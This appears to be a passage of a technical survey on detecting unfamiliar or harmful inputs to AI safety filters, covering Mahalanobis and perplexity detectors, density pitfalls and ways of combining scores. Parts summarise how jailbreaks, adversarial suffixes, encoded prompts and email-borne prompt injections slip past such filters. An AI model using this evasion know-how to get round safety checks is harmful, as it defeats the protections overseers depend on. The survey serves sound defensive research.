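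Perplexity therefore provided most of the gain in recall with about a ninth of the false alarms. Gemma's pretraining probably included some Swahili, which would lower the perplexity of Swahili text. The detectors might rank differently on other kinds of harmless but novel input.

The team then added 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the Mahalanobis detector's training data. The share of Swahili flagged fell from 98.4% to 7.6%, and average recall on the failures did not change.

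The formula for a Gaussian suggests why so few examples were enough. Suppose a developer fits the detector to 40,000 conversations whose variance in some direction is 1, and Swahili conversations lie 100 units from the mean in that direction. Adding twenty Swahili examples raises the variance by about $\tfrac{20}{40{,}000}\times100^2=5$, to 6. The distance of a new Swahili conversation from the mean then falls from 100 standard deviations to $100/\sqrt6$, or about 41.

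This makes false alarms easy to fix once someone has noticed them. But widening the cloud makes all Swahili look more familiar, including harmful Swahili, and this problem would not show up in any of the seven failure sets. Filtering Swahili would then depend on the guard, which had little or no training in the language.

### Adding the scores or letting either one decide

A weighted sum is one way to combine a guard's score with a detector's novelty score. The main alternative is an either-or rule, which flags a text if either score is above its own threshold.

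Either method needs scores on comparable scales. Reehorst and Schniter (2025), in *Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection*, point out that in a plain sum the larger score can overwhelm the smaller one, however uninformative it is. They convert each score to a p-value $q_l$, its rank among scores for familiar inputs, before combining. Fisher's method, which SpamBayes used to combine words, adds the logarithms of the p-values. Bonferroni's method uses only the smallest p-value, which makes it an either-or rule:

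$$t_{\text{Fisher}}=\sum_l \ln q_l,\qquad t_{\text{Bonferroni}}=\min_l q_l$$

In both cases, a low value leads to a flag.

*Multiple Testing Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Magesh, Veeravalli and colleagues, 2022) shows that neither adding the scores nor flagging an input when either score is high is always better. In a sum, a low score can offset a high one, while an either-or rule can miss an input whose scores are both moderately high. Suppose the guard and novelty scores are independent and each follows $N(0,1)$ on safe text, with higher values more suspicious. At a 1% false positive rate, the sum rule flags inputs whose scores total more than about 3.29, and the either-or rule flags inputs with at least one score above about 2.58.

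| Text | Guard score | Novelty score | Sum | Either-or |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very unfamiliar, but the guard is confident it is safe | −3 | 4 | 1, passes | Flagged |
| Somewhat suspicious on both counts | 2 | 2 | 4, flagged | Passes |

Developers add a novelty detector to catch text like that in the top row, which the either-or rule handles better. But adding the scores together can still flag such text if the novelty score is extreme enough, as happened with the Swahili conversations.

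Reehorst and Schniter propose a compromise that adds up the squares of the alarming scores and mostly leaves out the reassuring ones. In the simplest form of this rule, the 1% threshold for the two scores in the table is about 7.3. The top text scores 16 and the bottom one 8, so the rule flags both. Reehorst and Schniter's version beat Fisher's and Bonferroni's methods in tests on images.

There is also a theoretical case for a sum. Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2023), in *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection*, derive the best rule for a classifier that may decline to answer, either because it is unsure or because the input is unfamiliar. It should decline when

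$$(1-c_{\text{in}}-c_{\text{out}})\Bigl(1-\max_y P(y\mid x)\Bigr)+c_{\text{out}}\,\frac{p_{\text{new}}(x)}{p_{\text{known}}(x)}>c_{\text{in}}$$

Here $c_{\text{in}}$ is the cost of declining a familiar input, $c_{\text{out}}$ is the cost of accepting an unfamiliar one, and the fraction is the input's density among unfamiliar inputs divided by its density among familiar ones. With both costs at 0.1, even a completely confident classifier should decline once this ratio exceeds 1. If the ratio is close to zero, the classifier should decline when its confidence is below 87.5%. Doubt and novelty can also justify declining together when neither would be enough alone.

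This result supports the general form of Feng and colleagues' score, but not its specific terms. The first term in the theorem is the classifier's uncertainty, while theirs is the guard's harm score. The theorem also uses the density of all familiar text, safe and unsafe, whereas they fit only the density of safe text. And nobody knows $p_{\text{new}}$, the density of text that hasn't appeared yet.

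The either-or rule makes a deployed filter's false alarms easy to limit, because the share of safe texts flagged can't exceed the sum of the two separate rates, however the scores are related. If the guard and the detector each flag 0.5% of safe texts, the filter flags at most 1%. The developer can also see which part of the filter flagged a text, and so can treat known harms and unfamiliar texts differently. MOOD's combined results all use weighted sums, so they don't show how much the either-or rule would raise or lower recall.

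### The safe-to-unsafe line

To find out where the Mahalanobis detector helps, Feng and colleagues plotted the activations of their largest Qwen guard along the directions of greatest variation. Familiar conversations lay mainly along one line, with safe ones towards one end and unsafe ones towards the other. Flattery and controlling also lay along this line. Insecure code and the tool deceptions lay far from it, and the detector produced its largest relative gains on these categories.

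The relative improvement on insecure code was infinite because recall started at 0.0%, but it rose to only 3.2%, leaving almost all insecure code undetected. In percentage points, the detector improved recall most on jailbreaks, from 32.0% to 54.2%, and scheming, from 24.8% to 43.4%.

The two-density rule applies to this picture because a text can be far from both ends of the line. Suppose the safe centre is at 0, the unsafe centre is at 10, and both clouds have a spread of 1 in every direction. A new kind of failure lies at 2 along the line and 6 to the side. A guard that uses only the position along the line classifies it as safe. The two-density rule flags it as fitting neither class, because it is 6.3 from the safe centre and 10 from the unsafe one. A detector fitted only to safe text also scores it as unusual, but scores a typical known harm, at a distance of 10, as more unusual.

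MOOD doesn't test the two-density rule, however. It fits no density model to unsafe text and doesn't measure how many conversations are far from both classes, so it can't show whether a second density model would have improved on the single detector.

An unsafe density adds less when a guard is in place, because the guard already flags most known harms. It mainly affects texts that the guard passes and that have low probability under the safe density. Some of these are known harms that the guard missed. The unsafe density can identify them, but the filter must then block texts that fit only the unsafe density. If it flags only texts that fit neither density, adding the unsafe density will let those harms through.

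### An outlier test with two Gaussians

The jailbreak detector in *Revisiting JBShield* (Derya and Sunar, 2026) fits one Gaussian to harmless prompts and another to openly harmful ones, then flags a prompt if its distance to the nearer centre exceeds a threshold. This is the two-density rule with one shared threshold. It avoids the blind spot that a single Gaussian fitted to both classes would have in the region between them. Openly harmful prompts usually pass the detector, so the system relies on the model to refuse them.

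The detector represents each prompt with 15 numbers. At a given layer of the language model, the difference between the average activations for harmful and harmless prompts gives a "refusal direction". The detector measures how closely a prompt's activations align with that direction at the last five tokens in each of three layers. A covariance matrix for 15 numbers has only 120 distinct entries, so estimating it takes far fewer examples than it would for a full embedding. With covariance shrinkage, the detector caught all 164 jailbreaks in one test using 20 examples per class, and 79% using 10 per class.

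Derya and Sunar fitted the main version of their detector to 100 harmless and 100 harmful prompts, with no jailbreaks, using Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. At a threshold meant to flag 5% of ordinary prompts, harmless and openly harmful together, the detector caught every prompt in five of nine standard jailbreak collections and 58% to 96% of prompts in the other four. It caught the smallest share of natural-sounding prompts, whose activations resemble those of harmless ones. At a 1% threshold, it caught 81% of the 164 jailbreaks, down from 100%. Attackers who knew exactly how the detector worked succeeded with 7% of their harmful requests.

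In the tests of different sample sizes, Derya and Sunar set the threshold on the test prompts, which guaranteed an overall flag rate of 5%. With 100 examples per class, the detector flagged 7% of harmless prompts and 3% of openly harmful ones. Separate thresholds would let a developer control the harmless rate directly. All the unfamiliar prompts in these experiments were jailbreaks, so no test like the Swahili one shows how often the detector would stop a harmless user with an unusual request.

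## Whether low density shows that a text is unfamiliar

The two-density rule, safe-only detectors and single novelty detectors all rely on unfamiliar text getting a low density. Experiments on images showed that unfamiliar inputs can instead get a high density, and some experiments on text have found the same.

### House numbers and photographs

In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained the density model Glow on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and then used it to score images of house numbers. They repeated the test by scoring handwritten digits with a model trained on pictures of clothing.

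The paper, published at the ICLR conference in 2019, gives densities in bits per dimension. This is the negative base-2 logarithm of the density, divided by the number of values in the image, so a lower figure means a higher density.

| Training images | New images of the same kind | Unfamiliar images |
|---|---|---|
| Animals and vehicles | 3.464 | 2.389 (house numbers) |
| Clothing | 2.958 | 1.833 (handwritten digits) |

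Each photograph has 3,072 values, so the gap of 1.075 bits per value adds up to about 3,300 bits. A typical house number therefore had about $2^{3300}$ times the density of a typical new photograph. A filter that flagged low densities would have flagged the photographs before the house numbers.

Two other kinds of density model did the same, and averaging five Glow models didn't help. However, a model trained on house numbers did not give the photographs a higher density. Images of a single flat colour received a higher density than either collection, at 0.589 bits.

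Nalisnick and colleagues attribute the result to how much the pixels vary. Images of house numbers have roughly the same average pixel values as the photographs but vary less around them, so they fall within the range the photographs cover. Making an image greyer, which moves its pixels towards the middle of their range, raised its density.

### The typical set

In high dimensions, the point of highest density can be far from nearly all the data. For example, a standard Gaussian in 1,000 dimensions has independent coordinates, each with mean 0 and variance 1. Its density is highest at the centre, but a sample's squared distance from the centre is a sum of 1,000 squares that average 1 each, so samples lie about $\sqrt{1000}$, or 31.6, from the centre. The standard deviation of that distance is only 0.7, so nearly all samples lie between 29.5 and 33.7 from the centre.

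The density at the centre is $e^{500}$ times the density at a distance of 31.6, yet samples almost never land near the centre because there is so little space there. The volume of a thin shell at radius $r$ grows as $r^{999}$, while the density falls as $e^{-r^2/2}$. The share of samples at distance $r$ is proportional to the product,

$$r^{999}\,e^{-r^2/2},$$

which peaks at $r=\sqrt{999}\approx31.6$. The typical set is the region where the log density is close to its average, and it contains nearly all of the samples.

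Now suppose some unfamiliar texts have embeddings with the same centre as the familiar ones but half the spread in every direction. They lie at a distance of about 15.8 from the centre, where familiar texts almost never occur. Their density is about $e^{375}$ times that of a typical familiar text, so a rule that flags low densities passes all of them.

The two-density procedure has this weakness too. Its p-value is the share of calibration texts that score no higher than the new text, so a text at the centre gets a p-value of 1, the highest possible familiarity rating.

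Real embeddings aren't standard Gaussians, so only experiments can show how much unfamiliar text lands near the centre. Some probably does, which would help explain why plain Mahalanobis distance did worse than chance on three test sets in *Trust The Typical*.

### Testing for typicality

The simplest fix is to flag unusually high densities as well as unusually low ones. In the two-density procedure, a developer could compute one p-value from the low end of the calibration scores and another from the high end, then double the smaller. The limit on false alarms still holds because each end contributes at most half of it. Doubling the p-value raises the minimum number of calibration texts for a 1% limit from 99 to 199.

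Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, proposed a test of this kind for batches of inputs. It compares the average log density of $M$ new inputs with the average for the training data, and flags the batch if the difference exceeds a threshold $\epsilon$:

$$\left|\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}\log p(x_m)-\overline{\log p}_{\text{train}}\right|>\epsilon$$

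For a model trained on CIFAR-10, with a false-alarm rate of about 1%, the test flagged 42% of batches of two house-number images and every batch of ten.

Unfamiliar texts are much easier to detect in batches. Suppose their log densities average one standard deviation above those of familiar texts, with the same spread. At a 1% false positive rate, the test would flag about 6% of single unfamiliar texts, 72% of batches of ten and 99% of batches of 25. The 6% figure matters most for a safety filter, which usually has to classify one text at a time.

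Sometimes even large batches don't help. One of Nalisnick and colleagues' models, trained on images of clothing, gave images of letters almost exactly the same range of densities as clothing. The test flagged 1% of batches of 25 letters, no more than its false positive rate on clothing. If the two ranges coincide, density thresholds can't separate the two kinds of input, whether they exclude one end of the range or both.

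*Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) raises another difficulty. The theory of typical sets concerns long sequences of independent, identically distributed values. The 1,000 coordinates in the Gaussian example are such a sequence, so a single point was enough. But the numbers in an embedding depend on each other, and turning them into an independent sequence may be too difficult with limited data and an imperfect model.

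### Density depends on the coordinates

Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, argue that low density would be an unreliable sign of unfamiliarity even if a developer knew the true density exactly. Density measures how much probability there is per unit of space, so it changes when the space is stretched or squeezed. For a single number $x$ and an increasing function $f$,

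$$p_{\text{new}}(f(x))=\frac{p(x)}{f'(x)}$$

Suppose a filter uses only the length of a text, treated as a continuous quantity that follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 100 tokens. The developer could record the length itself, its logarithm, or its rank, meaning the share of texts that are shorter.

| Text | Density by length | Density by log length | Density by rank |
|---|---|---|---|
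| 1 token | 0.0099 | 0.0099 | 1 |
| 300 tokens | 0.0005 | 0.149 | 1 |

With length as the variable, the one-token text has about 20 times the density of the long text. With log length, the long text has about 15 times the density of the one-token text. With rank, every text has a density of 1, so none is improbable. All three variables contain the same information about the text.

Le Lan and Dinh prove that a suitable change of coordinates can give inputs almost any densities. In one dimension, a change with slope $f'(x)=p(x)/s(x)$ turns the original density $p(x)$ into any chosen score $s(x)$ that stays above some positive minimum. In two or more dimensions, a change of coordinates can swap the densities of a familiar and an unfamiliar point without changing the overall distribution. *Anomaly Detection under Coordinate Transformations* (2022) describes a case where the change leaves the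 familiar data with no low-density region, so a density test misses the anomalies.

Le Lan and Dinh argue that an embedding often comes from a process nobody fully understands, and that there is no general reason to expect its densities to match human judgements of what is unusual. They accept that developers don't choose embeddings to defeat their own detectors. Rescaling or rotating an embedding is harmless, because it multiplies every density by the same factor and so keeps the ranking of texts the same. But two embedding models usually differ in more complicated ways, so switching models may change the ranking.

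The formula doesn't apply directly to language models, which assign probabilities to sequences of tokens instead of densities to points. Le Lan and Dinh argue that a similar problem remains, because the probabilities depend on choices such as how to divide text into tokens. A text's probability also depends on how many other ways the same request can be phrased. If there are 1,000 equally common phrasings, each gets a thousandth of the request's total probability, however ordinary the request is.

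People can use the same mathematics to make inputs look familiar to density-based detectors, so a high density does not prove that a text is harmless.

### More accurate density models

Fitting the density more accurately doesn't necessarily improve detection. In an example from Li and colleagues, familiar inputs follow $N(0,1)$ and unfamiliar ones follow $N(2,1)$. A perfect model of the familiar inputs ranks points by their distance from 0 and separates the two kinds with an AUROC of 0.86. A model wrongly centred far to the left ranks points by how far right they are, and its AUROC is 0.92.

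The wrong model does better only because the unfamiliar inputs lie on the right. If they followed $N(-2,1)$ instead, its AUROC would be 0.08. The best score depends on where the unfamiliar inputs are, and a density model of familiar inputs contains no information about that.

The conflict also shows up in practice. Li and colleagues fitted a Gaussian to each class of ImageNet photographs and gradually replaced the fitted covariance matrix with one that has equal variance in every direction. The fit got worse, but detection of unfamiliar images steadily improved. This is the same operation as covariance shrinkage, so a developer might want more shrinkage than gives the best fit.

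*OOD Detection with immature Models* (2025) reports that partly trained density models usually detected unfamiliar images better than fully trained ones. Stopping training early isn't a reliable fix, though, because in the 2018 experiment the house numbers had a higher density than the photographs throughout training.

### Dividing by a background density

Another fix is to divide the density of familiar data by a background density, which describes data in general. A change of coordinates scales both densities by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same. The ratio of safe to unsafe density also has this advantage.

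*Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Ren, Liu and colleagues, 2019) treats each input as a mixture of background and meaningful content. In pictures of clothing, the background is the black area around the garment. Black pixels are easy to predict, so an image's density depended heavily on how many black pixels it had. Images of handwritten digits are mostly black, which explains their high density.

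Ren and colleagues trained a second model on the same pictures after randomly changing some of the pixels, usually 10% to 20% of them. This damages the shapes but leaves the general statistics of the background. The score is

$$\log\frac{p_{\text{familiar}}(x)}{p_{\text{background}}(x)}$$

and a low value means the input is suspicious. The black pixels contribute about equally to both densities and mostly cancel out.

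The AUROC rose from 0.09 to 0.99 on clothing and digits, and from 0.10 to 0.93 on photographs and house numbers. It rose less on DNA, from 0.63 to 0.76, where the task was to recognise short sequences from bacteria discovered after the training data ended. Related bacteria are much harder to tell apart than shirts and digits, so the DNA result is probably a better guide to how the method would do on subtle differences in text.

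The method requires a guess about what unfamiliar inputs look like. Ren and colleagues chose the amount of corruption using other unfamiliar data, such as bacteria discovered after those in the training data but before those in the test data. They also found that simulated data could be used instead.

A poor guess at the background leaves the original problem in place. Suppose the familiar density is the 1,000-dimensional Gaussian and the background is a Gaussian with the same centre and ten times the spread. The ratio of familiar density to background density is still highest at the centre, so an untypical text there still passes. The background corrects a misleadingly high familiar density only if the background density is also high for the same inputs.

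*A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) observes that the main fixes, including typicality tests and likelihood ratios, still reduce the density model's output to one or a few numbers. Its proposed method keeps more of the model's internal results, but it evaluates inputs in batches, so it doesn't help with a single text.

### Length

A language model's probability for a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so longer texts are less probable. Suppose an ordinary text of 300 tokens has an average surprise of 3 nats per token, and a near-gibberish text of 20 tokens has an average of 8. Their log probabilities are −900 and −160, so the near-gibberish is far more probable.

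Using newsgroup posts as the familiar text, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2024) tested two scores in *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*. The first is the probability of the whole text. The second is the ratio between the text's probability under a language model fine-tuned on the familiar text and its probability under the original pretrained model, which serves as the background. The table gives the AUROC for a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters.

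| Unfamiliar text | Probability alone | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences from film reviews (SST-2) | 0.008 | 1.000 |
| Short passages with a claim to check (RTE) | 0.063 | 1.000 |
| Full film reviews (IMDB) | 0.755 | 1.000 |

An AUROC of 0.008 means that the unfamiliar text was more probable in 99.2% of pairs. Length is probably the reason, since a sentence from a review is usually much shorter than a newsgroup post, while a full review is not. These collections also differ greatly in subject and style, which makes a perfect score for the ratio less impressive.

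The ratio did not work on short questions, which Zhang and colleagues say contain too little information. If fine-tuning adds 0.3 nats per token on familiar text, a familiar 300-token text gets a log ratio of 90, but a familiar 10-token question gets only 3, which chance variation can easily hide. They therefore had the fine-tuned model answer the question, then scored the question and answer together. A model fine-tuned on mathematics, asked whether the US has nuclear power plants, divided 30 states by 50 and gave 30 as its final answer. Such an answer makes the mismatch easier to detect, but the filter can't score the input until the model has answered.

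Perplexity removes the direct effect of length by averaging over tokens, but averages over few tokens vary more. Suppose each token's surprise has a mean of 3 nats and a standard deviation of 3, and tokens are independent. A filter that flags averages above 4 would flag roughly 15% of ordinary 10-token texts and 0.04% of ordinary 100-token ones. Nearly all the false alarms would affect people who write short messages. Calibrating separately for different lengths would even out the false-alarm rates.

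### Averages that hide strange tokens

Embeddings can lose unusual details in the same way, because many are averages over tokens. If five tokens in a 500-token text are each shifted by 10 units in some direction, the average moves by only 0.1. That shift is too small to notice if ordinary texts differ from one another by 0.5 in that direction.

*AP-OOD* gives an example in which averaging removes the difference. Each familiar text has one token near (1, 1) and one near (−1, −1), while each unfamiliar text has one near (−1, 1) and one near (1, −1). Both kinds average to about (0, 0), so any density fitted to the averages gives them the same scores, even though the individual tokens are easy to tell apart.

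AP-OOD's method replaces the plain average with several weighted ones. For a direction $w$ learned from familiar text, a token with embedding $z_t$ gets the weight

$$a_t=\frac{e^{\beta\,w^{\top}z_t}}{\sum_s e^{\beta\,w^{\top}z_s}}$$

With $\beta=0$ all the weights are equal, and with enough directions the method reduces to the Mahalanobis distance. With a larger $\beta$, a few tokens that point along $w$ can dominate the result.

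In the main test, the familiar text was BBC news and the detector used the token embeddings of a model trained to summarise it. On articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, Mahalanobis distance on plain averages had an AUROC of 0.69 and the weighted method had one of 0.97. Detecting these articles matters even though they are also news, because earlier research had found that such a model, given a CNN article, often wrote "All images are copyrighted" instead of a summary.

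The improvement depends on the task. For a translation model tested on eight other collections, the mean AUROC rose only from 0.71 to 0.75. AP-OOD also warns that results on particular collections may not show how well a detector handles other unfamiliar inputs.

Perplexity calculated on the model's summaries did worse than chance on the news articles, at 0.42, but on translation it did slightly better than Mahalanobis distance. AP-OOD attributes this to an article having many good summaries while a sentence has few good translations, so a summary can be surprising without being unfamiliar. Conversations with an AI system are also open-ended, so perplexity may have the same problem there.

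### Embeddings that leave out what is new

A density model can't detect a difference that the embedding doesn't record. Li and colleagues trained an image classifier to identify airplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy, then tested it on dogs. Its training had not required it to tell cats from dogs, and its internal features for the two overlapped almost entirely. Mahalanobis distance on those features detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance.

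Li and colleagues estimated how much of the problem lies in the features by training a simple classifier on labelled examples of both familiar and unfamiliar images. A real detector never has such labels, so the classifier's performance is a rough upper limit on what any detector could achieve with those features. Even with features from the largest model they tried, which was trained on internet-scale data, the classifier's AUROC was below 0.95 on the hardest set of images.

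Even features that record the difference may be hard to use. When Li and colleagues kept only the directions most useful for detecting a particular set of unfamiliar images, detection by Mahalanobis distance improved by more than ten percentage points on average, but the same directions made it worse at detecting other sets. A developer would therefore need to know what kind of novelty to expect to choose the right directions.

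The same trade-off applies to the embeddings in a safety filter. Training a guard on known harms may remove details from its embeddings that would reveal a new harm. But on MOOD, the Mahalanobis detector did much better with the trained guard's activations than with the original model's.

### What a second density changes

Adding an unsafe density doesn't correct for a poor embedding. If a new kind of harmful request gets the same embedding as an ordinary safe question, each density model gives the two texts the same score. The request's safe p-value is therefore high, and the two-density rule passes it whatever the unsafe density is.

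The two-density rule flags a text only when both scores are low, so it misses an unfamiliar text if either density wrongly gives it a high score. If each density makes this mistake on 20% of unfamiliar texts, and the errors are independent, the rule catches only 64% of them. Two detectors that backed each other up, so that a flag from either was enough, would catch 96% with the same error rates.

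The two densities' errors probably overlap, because both densities usually depend on the same embedding. If the errors overlapped completely, the rule would catch 80% of unfamiliar texts, as many as one density alone. The overlap reduces the number of unfamiliar texts missed by requiring both densities to be low, but it also makes agreement between the densities weak evidence that a text is familiar.

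Both detectors can fail on the same text if it lies outside both typical sets, the regions that contain nearly all examples of each class. Suppose safe and unsafe texts each follow a standard Gaussian in 1,000 dimensions, with centres 4 units apart. Nearly every real example is at least 29 units from its own centre, but a text at the safe centre is only 4 units from the unsafe one. Both p-values are therefore 1, and the filter reports that the text fits both classes, although it is unlike nearly all real examples of either. P-values that also treat unusually high densities as a poor fit would flag the text as fitting neither.

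A developer could fit both densities in each of several embeddings and flag a text if, in at least one embedding, it fits neither class. With three embeddings, limiting the false positive rate to one-third of 1% in each keeps the total at or below 1%, but requires at least 299 safe calibration texts. This method would catch a novelty that only one embedding represents, but not one that all three omit. Using one embedding for the safe density and a different one for the unsafe density would still let a text through if either embedding missed the novelty.

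## Which texts fit neither class, and which harmful texts do not

Unfamiliar text can differ from the training examples in style or meaning, and density models detect a change of style more reliably. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (Arora, Huang and He, 2021) calls these differences background shift and semantic shift. Background features, such as genre and formality, are equally common under every label, while semantic features help determine the label. For a safety filter, a text's language and format are mostly background, and what the text helps someone do is semantic.

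If a text's background features $b$ and semantic features $s$ are independent, its two densities are

$$p_{\text{safe}}(x)=p(b)\,p_{\text{safe}}(s),\qquad p_{\text{unsafe}}(x)=p(b)\,p_{\text{unsafe}}(s)$$

An unfamiliar language makes $p(b)$ small, which lowers both densities, so the two-density rule tends to flag the text. The density ratio stays the same because $p(b)$ cancels. A new kind of request in an ordinary style has a normal $p(b)$, so the two-density rule flags it only if $s$ is improbable enough to stand out from ordinary variation in the rest of the text. The split between $b$ and $s$ is rough in practice, since some subjects, such as explosives, are much more common in unsafe text.

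Arora and colleagues compared the perplexity of a language model trained on familiar text with the confidence of a classifier trained on the same text. Perplexity was the better detector in 11 of 12 tests where the source or style changed. With short film reviews as the familiar text, it detected reviews of businesses with an AUROC of 0.99, against 0.58 for confidence. Confidence was the better detector when the labels were new. With five news topics as the familiar text, it detected articles on 36 other topics with an AUROC of 0.79, against 0.60 for perplexity.

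None of these tests involved harmful text, but they suggest that a density model is more likely to flag a harmless question in an unusual style than a new kind of harmful request in a familiar one.

### Machine-optimised strings and the first perplexity filters

In 2023, researchers showed that a program could find meaningless strings that, when added to a harmful request, make a chat model comply. The strings look like scraps of words and punctuation, so several teams tried to detect them with perplexity.

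*Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity* (Alon and Kamfonas, 2023) used GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to measure the perplexity of 1,407 machine-optimised attack prompts. Nearly 90% scored above 1,000. However, some of the roughly 175,000 ordinary prompts in the study scored ten times higher than the attacks. Many of these were very short, and ordinary prompts with high scores tended to contain computer code, mathematics, misspelt English or other languages.

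The optimised prompts were long, so Alon and Kamfonas trained a classifier on both perplexity and length. It caught 355 of the 359 optimised prompts in the test set but none of the 23 human-written jailbreaks. Because it was trained on examples of the attack, it detects one known attack more than it measures unfamiliarity.

Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, set their filter's threshold at the highest perplexity of any prompt in AdvBench, a set of harmful requests. By design, the filter therefore passed plainly worded harmful requests and targeted only optimised adversarial strings. It caught at least 99% of the prompts containing these strings on each of five models, but also flagged about 6% of ordinary instructions.

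Their second filter checked each stretch of ten tokens, so that a long normal passage could not hide a short strange one. This raised the share of ordinary instructions flagged to 9% on average and 16% on the worst model. Each extra check adds another chance of a false alarm. A 300-token prompt has 30 stretches, and if each has an independent 0.5% chance of crossing the threshold, the filter flags 14% of these prompts. Jain and colleagues concluded that blocking so many harmless requests would be untenable, but that a perplexity filter could still be used to select prompts for other defences.

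The tests also included attackers who know about the filter and search for strings with low perplexity. These strings almost always passed the first filter, and about 20% passed the second, but they worked hardly better than the plain request. This result depends on the search programs available in 2023.

Later tests confirmed that perplexity filters miss attacks written in fluent language. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) covers attacks hidden in emails that Google's Gemini models read on a user's behalf. With the threshold set to flag 1% of harmless emails, a perplexity filter caught 75% of the machine-optimised strings aimed at one model and 69% of those aimed at another, but none of the attacks written in readable language. Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, also report no detections in 3,000 test records of fluent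 jailbreaks, such as role-play and hypothetical scenarios.

*Token-Level Adversarial Prompt Detection Based on Perplexity Measures and Contextual Information* describes a method for locating the strange part of a prompt more precisely, by judging each token on how well a language model predicts it. This could improve detection of short strings, but a fluent harmful request has no strange tokens.

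### One prompt in two representations

A harmful request with a meaningless string attached can fit neither class under one pair of density models but clearly fit the unsafe class under another. Suppose the request has 15 tokens with an average surprisal of 3 nats, and the string has 20 tokens with an average of 10. The request alone has a perplexity of about 20, but the full prompt averages 7 nats per token, a perplexity of about 1,100. If the densities are two language models, one trained on safe text and the other on unsafe text, both will probably assign the string very low probability, so the rule will label the prompt "neither".

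The string can have little effect on a prompt's embedding. *Reflex-Guard* (Ahmed, Borsha and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard that classifies prompts by their embeddings. The guard flagged all 60 harmful prompts with such strings attached and gave them an average probability of harm of 0.79. Ahmed and colleagues explain that the harmful request dominates the embedding because the strings add little meaning and averaging over tokens reduces their effect.

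Reflex-Guard is a classifier, so its scores show which side of the boundary these prompts fell on, not how close they are to known unsafe text. Still, if the prompts were close to that text, they would probably score high, and a two-density rule on those embeddings would label them "unsafe only".

The choice of representation matters most when a strange string is harmless. If someone pastes a corrupted line from a file into a question about cooking, perplexity could make the question look as strange as an attack, while an embedding dominated by the cooking question would place it near safe text. But an embedding that ignores strange strings also discards evidence of tampering, and that evidence would matter if the harmful request were of a new kind.

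### Encoded and garbled text

Enciphered text should fit neither class if neither training set contains ciphers. Some unsafe training sets do contain them, as examples of jailbreaks. The unsafe density may then be high for enciphered text, and the rule may label even a harmless message "unsafe only".

A simple measurement, the number of characters per token, detects common encodings in English. Tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens, give frequent strings their own token, so an ordinary word often needs just one. Enciphered words are rare strings, so the tokenizer breaks them into fragments. In an example from *Broken-Token* (Zychlinski and Kainan, 2025), a 613-character passage takes 128 tokens in English and 294 in a cipher, which is 4.8 and 2.1 characters per token, respectively.

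Zychlinski and Kainan applied five encodings, including reversed text and binary code, to about 20,000 English prompts. A threshold of 2.7 to 2.9 characters per token, depending on the tokenizer, separated encoded from ordinary prompts with more than 99% accuracy. The threshold worked on texts as short as about three tokens. A moving window can also find an encoded passage inside an ordinary prompt.

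Perplexity alone did not clearly separate the two groups. One likely reason is that some encodings are easy to predict. For text written in binary, a tokenizer that groups digits in threes produces only eight different tokens. A language model that has picked up the pattern can therefore have a perplexity of about 8 or lower, and ordinary English can easily have a higher one.

Repetition causes the same problem in plain text. Arora and colleagues tested perplexity using sentence pairs with a short phrase repeated five times as the unfamiliar text. The AUROC was 0.20, meaning the altered pairs usually scored as more familiar than normal ones. If both densities are language models, repetitive nonsense could fit both classes. Also flagging unusually high densities would catch some of it.

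Embeddings can fail on encoded text in a different way. Without a decoding step, Reflex-Guard flagged only 7 of 100 encoded harmful prompts, with an average probability of harm of 0.09. With decoding, it flagged all 100. Ahmed and colleagues say that encoded prompts look similar to harmless text in the embedding. If the two are close enough, the two-density rule also passes the prompts as safe. Where decoding is possible, it is a better remedy than any density, because the filter can then classify the actual message. A filter could use the number of characters per token to find texts to decode.

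### Languages missing from training

A text in a language absent from both training sets should fit neither class, whether or not it is harmful. In the Swahili test, this held for Mahalanobis distance but much less for perplexity, probably because the language model's pretraining data included Swahili. Some embedding models also place translations close together, which would put a Swahili recipe near an English one.

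Characters per token confuses some languages with ciphers. Chinese and Arabic need many short tokens, so Zychlinski and Kainan's threshold mistakes much ordinary text in them for encoded text. They correct this with a second tokenizer, from GPT-2, which splits a single Chinese character into several pieces. Each piece decodes to at least one character, so the lengths of the decoded pieces add up to more than the length $L(x)$ of the text:

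$$\frac{\sum_t L(\text{decoded token }t)}{L(x)}>1$$

The ratio is 1 for English and for the tested encodings, so the filter can recognise text in another script before deciding whether its tokens are suspiciously short. The tests did not include encoded Chinese or Arabic.

A language that appears in only one training set may be a worse problem than one missing from both. Suppose only the safe examples include Spanish. In an embedding that strongly reflects language, a harmful Spanish request lies near the safe Spanish texts and far from every unsafe text, so the rule labels it "safe only". If only the unsafe examples include Spanish, harmless Spanish requests look unsafe. A developer can reduce both errors by collecting safe and unsafe examples in the same languages.

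Test sets need the same balance. Reflex-Guard's test set includes 800 harmful prompts based on a Bengali collection, while all its harmless prompts come from a general set of English instructions. A guard that flagged all Bengali text would score perfectly on those 800 prompts.

### Unusual formats

Computer code, tables, web addresses and tool calls should also fit neither class if the training sets lack them. Alon and Kamfonas's results show that such formats easily raise perplexity, even in harmless prompts. A public collection of safe instructions can lack formats that a product's users commonly send.

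A filter can flag a format without detecting harm within it. If every tool call gets a low density, the filter flags honest and deceptive calls alike. Once the developer adds honest calls to the safe examples, a deceptive call may differ from them by only one false sentence, so the filter may miss it. This would fit the poor results of Feng and colleagues' detectors on tool deceptions.

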